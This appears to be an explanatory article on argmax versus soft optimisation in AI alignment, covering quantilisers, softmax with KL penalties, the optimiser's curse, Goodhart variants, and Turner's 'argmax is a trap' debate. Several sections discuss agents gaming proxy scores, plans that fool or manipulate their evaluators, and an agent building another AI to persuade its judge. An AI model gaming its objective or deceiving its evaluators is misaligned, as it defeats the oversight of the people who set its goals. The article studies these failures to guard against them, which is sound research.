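# Argmax and soft optimisation in AI alignment: why hard maximisation was expected to cause trouble, and what softening it solves

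## What are argmax and soft optimisation?

Argmax and soft optimisation are ways for an artificial agent to choose between plans based on their scores. An argmax agent carries out the highest-scoring plan it considers. The name is short for "the argument that maximises", and the method is also called hard maximisation. Soft optimisation covers any rule that favours high-scoring plans only to a limited degree. The distinction matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, because the score is usually a stand-in for something that nobody knows how to write down in full. Soft optimisation would only waste value if the score were complete, but when the score leaves out something people care about, a plan may score highest precisely because of the omission.

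Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment. His page *Mild optimization*, on the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an advanced AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser would stop after painting the car, but a hard maximiser might go on to fill galaxies with pink cars. Giving it a small goal does not prevent this. Suppose its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and some further effort would always raise the chance a little. The page lists thirteen other names for mild optimisation, including "soft optimization" and "optimehzation".

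Yudkowsky also distinguishes mildness from low impact. An argmax agent penalised for its side effects would reduce the measured side effects as far as it could, exploiting any flaw in how the designer measured them.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, gave the idea its best-known exact form, the quantiliser, in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. According to MIRI's *New paper* announcement, a quantiliser that draws on human behaviour acts like a compromise between a human and a maximiser. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists mild optimisation among eight open research problems. It also describes makeshift versions that engineers already used, such as stopping training early so that a model does not overfit its data, and limiting how far ahead a chess program searches so that a human opponent has a chance.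 Many AI systems of the time were mild only because they were weak, and that kind of restraint does not last as systems become more capable.

### The terms

A plan $a$ is an option the agent can choose. It can be a single action, a written answer, or a policy for a long course of action.

The proxy objective is the score that the agent has received or learned, $s(a)$. The true value, $v(a)$, is how good the plan is by the standard that the proxy was meant to capture. MIRI gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market. Its proxy is profit, and it has no regard for whether its trades cause a crash. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the relation as a sum, which in the present notation is

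$$v(a) = s(a) + i(a).$$

Here $i(a)$ stands for everything the designer cares about but left out of the score. The agent has access to $s$ but not $i$, so it cannot simply correct for what the score omits.

The base distribution, $p(a)$, gives the probability that a trusted source would choose each plan $a$. The source might be a human, a set of human demonstrations, or a program that imitates humans. "Trusted" means only that the source's plans do tolerable harm on average, and some could still be harmful.

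Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that a given rule of choice picks plan $a$. The probability ratio $\pi(a)/p(a)$ is how many times more likely the plan is under that rule than under the base distribution. For a terrible plan that is rare under the base distribution, this ratio tells us how much more often the agent will choose it.

### A thousand plans

To compare the rules, suppose there are 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. For 999 of them, the proxy score equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining plan is corrupt, with a proxy score of 100 and a true value of −1,000. In Carey's terms, $i(a)$ is −1,100 for this plan and zero for every other.

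An agent that ignores the scores and draws a plan at random can expect a true value of

$$\frac{999 \times 5 - 1{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 4.0.$$

Without the corrupt plan the average would be 5, so the chance of picking it lowers the random agent's average by about one point. An argmax agent always picks the corrupt plan, because 100 is the highest score on the list, and gets −1,000.

The proxy is exactly right about 99.9% of the plans, but argmax selects the one corrupt plan it gets wrong. A tester who checked a hundred plans at random would miss that plan about nine times in ten and might reasonably approve the proxy for use.

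### Rules for choosing

Argmax itself has the shortest formula:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, s(a).$$

Argmax picks the plan with the highest proxy score among all the plans considered. It doesn't use the base distribution, so it will pick a plan that no human would think of over an ordinary one if that plan's proxy score is higher.

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a set threshold $t$:

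$$\pi(a) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ \mathbb{E}[s(a)] \ge t.$$

The expectation matters when the agent is unsure how a plan will turn out; in the thousand-plan example each score is certain. Taylor and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Simon's 1956 work and note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it for AI. In the pink-car case, the threshold might be a 0.95 chance that a car ends up pink. But the rule does not determine which acceptable plan the agent takes, and extreme plans also pass. With a threshold of 9, a satisficer facing the thousand plans may take any of a hundred ordinary ones, or the corrupt one. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, and that strategy would pass, so the outcome depends on the order in which the agent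 searches.

The quantiliser fills that gap by fixing the probabilities. It ranks the plans by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$ as measured by base probability, and picks at random from what it has kept:

$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} p(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the cut falls in the middle of a plan's probability, that plan receives the remaining share. With $q = 0.01$, the quantiliser in the example chooses between the corrupt plan and the nine best ordinary ones, each with a one-in-ten chance. With $q = 1$, it reproduces the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes an argmax agent restricted to plans the base distribution could have produced. Carey therefore describes imitation and optimisation as its two extremes. No plan's probability ratio can exceed $1/q$, and Taylor's guarantees depend on that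 cap.

The softmax rule has no sharp cut-off. It multiplies each plan's base probability by an exponential function of its score:

$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{s(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b p(b)\, e^{s(b)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature $\beta$ sets the softness. If two plans are equally likely under the base distribution and one scores a point higher, the rule makes the higher-scoring plan about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, but only about 1.1 times as likely at $\beta = 10$. A very high temperature gives the base distribution, and a temperature near zero gives argmax. Unlike $q$, the temperature does not by itself limit the probability ratio, because the ratio also depends on how large the plan's score is, and a large score may be an error.

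Best-of-$n$ is the easiest of these rules to run. The agent draws $n$ plans from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy score. If $F(a)$ is the base probability of drawing a plan that scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower, then with no ties between scores

$$\pi_n(a) = F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $n$ draws scores higher than $a$, and the second removes the cases in which all of them score lower. Best-of-$n$ is argmax over a short random list, and it is soft only because the list is short. It makes any plan at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The agent only needs a source it can sample from, not an explicit table of base probabilities.

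### What the softmax rule maximises

The exponential in the softmax rule can look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple trade-off: obtain a high expected score without moving far from the base distribution. The usual measure of how far is the KL divergence (after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

This is the average, over the plans that the rule picks, of the logarithm of the probability ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if the rule can pick a plan that the base distribution could not produce. In the thousand-plan example, argmax is $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the base distribution, and the quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats from it.

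Now suppose that an agent chooses a whole distribution over plans, and that it wants the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence to be as large as possible. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) both give short proofs that the softmax rule is the unique answer. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and solving for the score gives

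$$s(a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{p(a)} + \beta \ln Z.$$

Average this over any distribution $\pi$ and subtract the penalty, and the terms combine into

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ does not depend on the agent's choice of $\pi$. The last term lowers the total unless $\pi$ is the softmax rule, in which case it is zero.

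So the softmax agent is also a maximiser, but it maximises over distributions, with a penalty for concentration, while argmax maximises over single plans. Without the penalty, choosing a distribution would not soften the agent, because the best distribution would put all its probability on the top-scoring plan. Applying the penalty to single plans does not soften the agent either. An agent that picks the one plan with the highest $s(a) + \beta \ln p(a)$ is an argmax agent with an amended score. In the example, it will take the corrupt plan at any $\beta$, because all thousand plans have the same base probability.

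The result is old and has been discovered several times. Dymetman finds the same exponential form in statistical physics, in control theory in the 2000s and in reinforcement learning, and reports that researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it independently. Its main use today is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a language model towards answers that people rate highly. The reference model is the base distribution, and a reward that reflects human preferences is the score. However, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many of the algorithms in use optimise stand-ins for the theoretical objective and so only approximate it.

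### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that can be used to compare how strongly different rules optimise. It is based on how small a target the agent hits. The measure takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, by the agent's own ranking, and then the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good, the result is about 20 bits. The same measure applies to plans, where the fraction is the probability under the base distribution of a plan at least as good as the one chosen.

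Choosing from the top fraction $q$ therefore takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimisation. Choosing from the top half takes one bit, and each further halving adds another. The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ uses about 6.6 bits, and argmax over a thousand equally likely plans uses about 10. A quantiliser's KL divergence from the base distribution is the same quantity measured in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

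The count depends heavily on the base distribution. A page of readable English gets a very high count when compared with random strings of letters, but a low one when compared with pages written by people. Ten bits above random typing achieves nothing useful for an agent, while ten bits above a competent human may produce something clever or something corrupt. The count also doesn't measure effort. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post objected, correctly, that it leaves out the number of trials a search needs. It records only how high the choice ranked, however much computing went into finding it.

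The example of the thousand plans shows only one kind of problem, a mistake in the score. Writers on alignment have also worried about others, such as agents that gather power whatever their goal and soft optimisers that build hard maximisers to do their work. The remaining questions are what goes wrong when an agent chooses by argmax, and which of those problems softening solves.

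## Why was hard maximisation expected to go wrong?

The thousand-plan example includes a corrupt plan by assumption, so argmax was bound to fail. A general case against hard maximisation needs a reason to expect such plans in practice. The oldest proposed reason comes from decision analysis, which advises firms and governments on how to compare options. When estimates are noisy, the option with the highest estimate is probably worth less than its estimate. This is true of almost any noisy score, but it does not by itself make argmax harmful.

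### The optimiser's curse

If a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, it should expect that project to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

The proof is short. Write the error in a plan's score as $e(a) = s(a) - v(a)$, and suppose that the error averages zero for every plan. Let $a^*$ be the plan with the highest score and $b$ the plan with the highest true value. Plan $a^*$ scores at least as high as $b$, while $b$ is worth at least as much as $a^*$, so

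$$e(a^*) = s(a^*) - v(a^*) \;\ge\; s(b) - v(b) = e(b).$$

The error in $b$ averages zero because the errors don't affect which plan is truly best. So the error in the winning score averages at least zero, and more than zero if the errors ever change which plan wins.

If three options are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options the average is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options differ in value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They corrected a mistake in their simulation in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). When the three true values are one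 standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published, and decision-makers pick the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and they pick the best option 98% of the time.

Now take 1,000 options whose true values also vary. Each true value is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and each error is an independent draw from the same distribution. The score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, which puts the highest score at about $3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$. Value and error follow the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

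$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = \frac{s}{2}.$$

The winner is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, half its score. It is still the best choice, because an option's expected value, $s/2$, rises with its score $s$. An option picked at random is worth 0 on average, and a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$, which picks at random among the top ten, gets about 1.9. Softening lowers this agent's expected value by about 0.4 and has almost no benefit, because the argmax winner is worth less than zero only about once in a thousand tries.

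Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision-maker starts with a prior expectation of what options of this kind are worth and pulls each estimate towards it, more strongly when the estimate is noisier. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the ranking doesn't change, so the firm picks the same project but budgets more realistically.

The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label reads 60. Argmax on the labels picks the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, while someone who allowed for the noise would pick the first box and get 50.

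*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the easiest kind of proxy failure to beat, because Bayes' rule handles it. That is true as long as the agent models its own errors correctly. In the thousand-plan example, an agent that halved every score would put the corrupt plan at 50 and the best ordinary plan at 5, and would still choose the corrupt one. The correction would help only if the agent already suspected that a score of 100 was less trustworthy than a score of 10.

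### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The optimiser's curse is one case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that had all gone by that name.

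Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimiser's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the cause is a model that was too simple all along, such as a straight line fitted to a stretch of a curve that happened to look straight. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of such a change of regime is,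 in the present notation,

$$v = \begin{cases} s + x & \text{if } s \le c,\\ s + y & \text{if } s > c.\end{cases}$$

The thousand-plan example fits this exactly, with $x = 0$, $y = -1{,}100$ and the boundary $c$ anywhere between 10 and 100.

Causal Goodhart happens when a system acts on a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. A system that learns to favour length will then produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a teacher who alters the grades in the register raises them without helping students learn more.

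Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. If that agent knows which measure the first will select on, it can make the options it wants score highly. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models it tested as too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and so unlikely to show these effects. It cautions against extending its results to stronger models.

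These mechanisms differ in how much damage they do. With well-behaved noise, regressional Goodhart only means that the chosen plan falls short of its score. Causal Goodhart mainly wastes effort, but it does harm when that effort displaces work towards the goal, as when coaching for a test takes up teaching time. The extremal and adversarial kinds can make the top-scoring plan far worse than an ordinary one. The extremal kind is also hard to foresee, because the relationship between the proxy and the goal can look sound until it breaks.

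### When does disappointment become harm?

When value and error are both normally distributed, a high score is good evidence of high value, because two fairly large numbers are a much more likely explanation than a single enormous one. For example, a score of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10. The normal density falls off as $e^{-x^2/2}$, so the first combination has a density proportional to $e^{-25}$ and the second to $e^{-50}$, which is about 70 billion times smaller.

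If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large overestimates are rare but not exponentially rare, one enormous error can become the more likely explanation for a high score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated how the expected true value changes as an agent becomes more selective, assuming that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the error is independent of them. With an exponentially distributed error, the expected true value rises and then levels off. With a power-law error, whose tail is heavier, it rises at first and then falls back to the average for a random plan, by which point the agent is selecting almost entirely for error.

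The tail of the true value also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that if it is heavier than the tail of the error, the correlation between score and value among the top plans approaches 1. In a field where a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest, an extreme score may well be accurate, and an agent that avoided the top-scoring plans would lose a great deal of value.

So heavy-tailed error can make optimisation useless, but if the error is independent of the value, the agent does no worse than choosing at random. In the thousand-plan example, argmax does far worse than random, which requires the largest errors to fall on bad plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse plans. As the agent becomes more selective, the expected true value of its chosen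 plan falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a second example, in which the true value cannot be negative and low-value plans tend to have larger errors. There, optimising the score pushes the true value towards zero, the worst it can be. They also show that dependence alone is not enough to cause this. If value and error are jointly normal, then at high scores the true value makes up a fixed share of the score:

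$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Cov}(v, e)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

For the 1,000 options above, this gives one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, a strongly negative covariance between value and error can make the share negative, and then a higher score predicts a worse plan. But the numerator is also the covariance between score and value, so such a proxy already ranks ordinary plans backwards, and a modest test would expose it. Tests can miss the harm only if score and value are related differently among the top-scoring plans than elsewhere. A heavy tail or a change of regime can cause that difference.

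Ordinary testing is poor at detecting either. Across all thousand plans, the correlation between score and true value is about −0.65, but in any sample that misses the corrupt plan it is 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for power-law errors. Under this rule, if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing more selectively than the top 49% may backfire, and choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

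They also simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimated how strongly tastes drift, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest proxy score (61,099) scored 986 on the goal. The model is invented and has one adjustable parameter, so we cannot use it to estimate how common such failures are.

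### Objectives that leave something out

A fairly general reason to expect high scores and bad plans to go together is that a plan can raise its score by using up things the score does not count.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes this precise. The state of the world has $L$ attributes, $x_1, \dots, x_L$, and a person's utility $U(x)$ rises with each of them. The agent's objective is a proxy that includes only some of these attributes and rises with each one it includes. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so they must satisfy a constraint $C(x) \le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully in use, the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

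By their first theorem, if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the agent could still raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, which doesn't count towards the score, and giving it to an included one.

One example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the shared constraint is that their squares sum to at most 100. The best feasible state gives each attribute 5, for a utility of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero. The agent will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero, and utility will drop to about 14.1.

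That loss is real but limited, because the omitted attributes can fall only to zero. According to the second theorem, complete optimisation of the proxy will push utility to or below any given level, however low, if the minimum for even one omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every continuous, increasing proxy that omits an attribute. The theorem requires, loosely, that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy this condition.

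The theorem does not depend on random errors or trickery. An agent can measure revenue and engagement perfectly and still ruin the attributes its proxy omits. The result is limited, though, because it describes only where optimisation ends up. In the recommender example, utility rises for a while before it falls, which favours stopping early. The result also depends heavily on the shared constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent could hold the omitted attributes fixed, a suitable proxy would match true utility exactly. But the designer would then need to protect many attributes without knowing what they are.

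A second possible remedy is for people to keep replacing the proxy as the world changes, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the agent might destroy resources for a tiny gain in score, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. The remedy also works only if the agent lets people change its objective.

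### The "argmax is a trap" argument

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made a more sweeping argument, under the heading "argmax is a trap". They considered an agent that uses an evaluator to score every possible plan and then picks the plan with the highest score. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which no real computer could run.

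Turner and Baker argue that considering one more plan can hurt an agent that can do many different things over a long time, even though the agent can always ignore the plan. An extra plan cannot hurt if the evaluator is accurate, and in the normal case moderate noise does not change this.

A plan here is a sequence of actions. An agent with $k$ possible actions at each of $T$ steps has $k^T$ plans, so ten actions over a hundred steps give $10^{100}$. The argument also requires an expressive action space, meaning that sequences of actions can bring about a wide range of results, such as a persuasive speech or a working computer program. Any simple evaluator will then probably give a very high score to some plans that do not achieve the goal. If even one of these outscores every plan that does achieve it, argmax will select a plan that fails.

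Turner and Baker think that careful evaluation would not prevent this. They imagine an agent meant to produce diamonds, and a team of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years studying how many diamonds each of its plans would yield. Some possible plan would damage the judgement of everyone on the team and make them report an enormous number of diamonds. The designer could add a filter that gives the lowest possible score to anything suspicious, such as a plan that begins by writing a superintelligent program. But the filter would then be part of the evaluator, so it too would have to be right about every plan.

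The number of plans matters less to this argument than it seems to. If value and error were independent and normal, as in the earlier calculation, the best of $10^{100}$ plans would score about 21 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that score would still come from real value. A larger search is dangerous only if some plans have errors larger than the score any plan could get from its value alone. The argument therefore depends on the claim that such plans exist for any evaluator simple enough to build, which Turner and Baker support with examples rather than a proof. The claim is plausible because designers can test an evaluator on only a tiny share of the plans the search will cover.

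Capping the score weakens the argument somewhat, because if no plan can score above 1, good plans might tie with the ones that fool the evaluator. Turner conceded this but expected many bad plans to reach the maximum as well. One critic proposed that the evaluator spend nearly all of its 5,000 years improving itself before looking at a plan, and return an error if it was still unsure. Turner answered that an evaluator could still be exploited unless it was perfectly robust. That seems too strong. An evaluator that refuses every plan it cannot follow could still have flaws, but far fewer plans could exploit them. It would also reject many good plans.

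### Is a plan that fools the evaluator dangerous?

Another critic accepted that some plans would fool the evaluator but doubted that they would be dangerous. In this critic's view, the argument confuses two kinds of evaluator. If the evaluator is a person in the outside world, the agent can deceive or threaten them, which is plainly harmful. An evaluator inside the agent only assigns numbers to imagined plans, so a plan that exploits one of its quirks might be gibberish, and carrying it out might have little effect.

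Turner replied that the argument never depended on the agent being able to reach its evaluator physically. He also argued that open-ended settings matter because many more things can happen in the world than in a video game, so it is much easier to find a real situation that manipulates the person judging it than a game position that does.

This answers the charge of confusion, but it shows only that argmax will fail to do what its designer wanted. Turner himself said that a plan found by argmax over a person's values would probably be garbage, perhaps leaving the person twitching on the floor. Such an agent would be useless, and its designers would notice and switch it off.

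Turner also used a counting argument to explain why the agent might be dangerous and not just useless. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each of a hundred steps. If persuading the evaluator directly takes 50 steps, the other 50 can be anything, which gives $10^{50}$ such plans. If building another AI to do the persuading takes only 40 steps, 60 are left free, which gives $10^{60}$ plans, ten billion times as many. An agent picking at random among the top-scoring plans would then almost certainly build the other AI, which might well be dangerous.

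The arithmetic is sound, but the argument only works if the evaluator models each plan's consequences in such detail that an AI inside the modelled future could persuade it. A cruder evaluator would probably be fooled by something simpler and more harmless, such as a meaningless string of actions that happens to score highly. The danger is therefore greatest for evaluators that model the world well but are not robust. The argument also assumes that the search compares every plan, and no physical computer could list $10^{100}$ of them.

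## Do capable agents choose by argmax at all?

Since no physical computer could list $10^{100}$ plans, a real agent must plan some other way. Turner thinks this matters for alignment. In two follow-up essays, he argued that an evaluator needs to withstand every possible plan only if the designer builds an agent that looks for ways to exploit it. People don't plan like that, and he sees no reason why a capable AI should.

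### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner explains the idea with a parable. A mother wants her son to stop misbehaving at school, and she can give him one of two motives. With the first, he is "evaluation-child" and cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, while with the second he is "value-child" and cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two boys act alike. Then evaluation-child starts to understand his mother better. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so his mental model of her scores plans slightly higher if they keep him near the teacher, and he starts to work a little less. Much later, when he is far cleverer than she is, he finds that if he draws strange runes on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her returns a score of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason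 to look for such a trick, because drawing runes isn't hard work.

Turner calls evaluation-child a grader-optimiser, meaning an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator. An agent can use evaluations without being one. For example, someone might think of five ways to spend a day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were instead to carry out the plan he would rate as most fun. He would then welcome a plan that tricked him into a high rating, even if he knew that the day itself would be dull.

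The definition covers what the trained agent pursues, not how developers trained it. For example, developers might reward an AI each time it touches a diamond. The reward would shape the AI's habits, but the AI would not necessarily end up pursuing high reward.

### Choosing how to search

Value-child also needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones, and it will have flaws. Turner's answer is that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, will avoid searches likely to turn up those flaws. The alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar suggested a way to make this precise. Before using a search method $m$, the agent can estimate how good the plan it returns, $a_m$, is likely to be. Evaluation-child wants the method with the highest expected score, $\mathbb{E}[s(a_m)]$, so he will search as widely as he can. Value-child wants the one with the highest expected true value, $\mathbb{E}[v(a_m)]$,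 and he may predict that a very wide search would return a plan that fools him.

Suppose an agent facing the thousand plans knows that one of them is corrupt but not which. It can work out that a full search will return the corrupt plan, whose true value is −1,000. If it draws three plans at random and takes the best, it has a 0.3% chance of drawing the corrupt plan, and its expected true value is about 4.5. This reflective agent needs only a rough idea of how common the bad plans are and how much harm they do, whereas a Bayesian agent that corrects its scores would have to know which scores to distrust.

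It does need that idea, though, and it has to measure harm by the right standard. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, pointed out that value-child is protected only from what he himself would consider mistakes. A programmer may want diamonds and build an AI that values "diamonds" in a slightly different sense. The AI will then look for clever ways to make lots of what it calls diamonds, and to the programmer it will seem to be exploiting a loophole. Byrnes considers this the same conflict as before, except that the description no longer mentions the programmer.

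Turner's essays sketched a program for a diamond-valuing agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes, adopts the first one that raises the plan's score from its diamond evaluator, and repeats until no sampled change is an improvement. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, couldn't see why this was not a grader-optimiser, since the loop exists only to raise the evaluator's output.

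A search can be powerful even if it considers only a few plans at a time. Suppose one random change in five is an improvement, and the program makes forty improvements in a row. In a random series of forty changes, every change would be an improvement only once in $5^{40}$ tries, or about $10^{28}$.

Turner replied that the difference is in which changes the agent thinks of. Training that rewarded high evaluator outputs would teach an agent to propose things like studying the evaluator's code, whereas an agent that had learned from making diamonds would mostly propose ways to make diamonds. Shah accepted that training history would matter but noted that the argument for value-child had left it out. He asked why the mother wouldn't get an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work, enrols in ever harder courses and gets steadily worse grades. Turner's defence is that such motives are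 possible because some people do care about working hard, but this doesn't explain how a developer could produce them reliably.

### Is a limited search still argmax?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, asked whether such an agent would still be maximising among the plans it had not ruled out. Turner thought "argmax" was a misleading word for this. He said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work goes into coming up with them.

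Dai also doubted that a modest search is safe, since people search only a little and still fall for scams, join cults and adopt crazy ideologies. Turner answered that these mistakes are usually caused by other people, who have shaped the ideas to win converts. Dai thought that many bad ideologies come from people who are honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted that this made dangerous thoughts seem more common than he had assumed, but not that it supported argmax.

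Dai's next point is stronger. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to do as much searching as a society does. If a fraction $d$ of the plans an agent thinks of would fool it, the chance that it meets at least one among $N$ plans is

$$1 - (1-d)^N.$$

With $d = 0.001$, as in the thousand-plan example, an agent that makes a thousand decisions and considers three plans each time has about a 95% chance of considering at least one corrupt plan. Reflection would have to make such plans much rarer or help the agent recognise them. Turner expects a reflective agent to steer away from them, but the argument depends on how well it would do so, and he gives no estimate of that.

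### Would an argmax agent win?

Dai also expected an AI that gives up argmax to lose a fair contest, such as economic competition from equal starting resources, against an AI that comes as close to argmax as it can. If he is right, developers would have to make their AIs less competitive to make them safe, and many would refuse.

Turner thinks this is backwards because argmax wastes computation. The agent searches through every input to its evaluator, including the ones that would fool it, and then has to harden the evaluator against what the search finds. He compares this to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast, an image from Arbital. He thinks a better agent would avoid searching through inputs that fool its evaluator in the first place.

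Dai pointed to charitable funders in the effective altruism movement, who receive many proposals, some written to exploit the funders' judgement. Nobody calls the funders' work hopeless, and they try to make their evaluation harder to fool. Turner agreed that they should, since some people already want to fool them, but argued that someone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to include such people.

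Whether Turner's reply succeeds depends on whom the winning plan harms. Sometimes the argmax agent carries out a meaningless plan that its evaluator mistakenly rated highly, gains nothing, and loses to a more careful rival. But a plan can also be excellent for the agent and bad for everyone else. MIRI's stock trader, for example, may get rich from a trade that crashes the market, while a softer rival that avoids extreme trades falls behind. Turner's point about wasted computation doesn't help the softer agent in that case, which is the one Dai has most reason to worry about.

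### Does uncertainty make planners soft?

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell gives a separate reason to doubt that capable agents use argmax. Predictions get worse the further ahead an agent plans, because physical randomness and the agent's approximations add error at every step. The estimated values of distant outcomes are therefore very noisy, and an agent that picks the highest estimate mostly selects for noise. Cannell concludes that argmax is nearly useless outside toy problems and that competent planners need something closer to softmax. His example is soft actor-critic, a training method that rewards agents for varying their choices as well as for doing well.

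The earlier calculation with 1,000 options can test this if the errors now have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ instead of 1. The expected true value of the top-scoring option is then about

$$\frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ this gives 2.3, as before. With $\sigma = 10$ it gives 0.32, so Cannell is right that heavy noise removes most of the benefit of argmax. But the quantiliser that picks at random among the top ten has a slightly lower expected value, about 0.27, so softening still doesn't help when every estimate is equally noisy.

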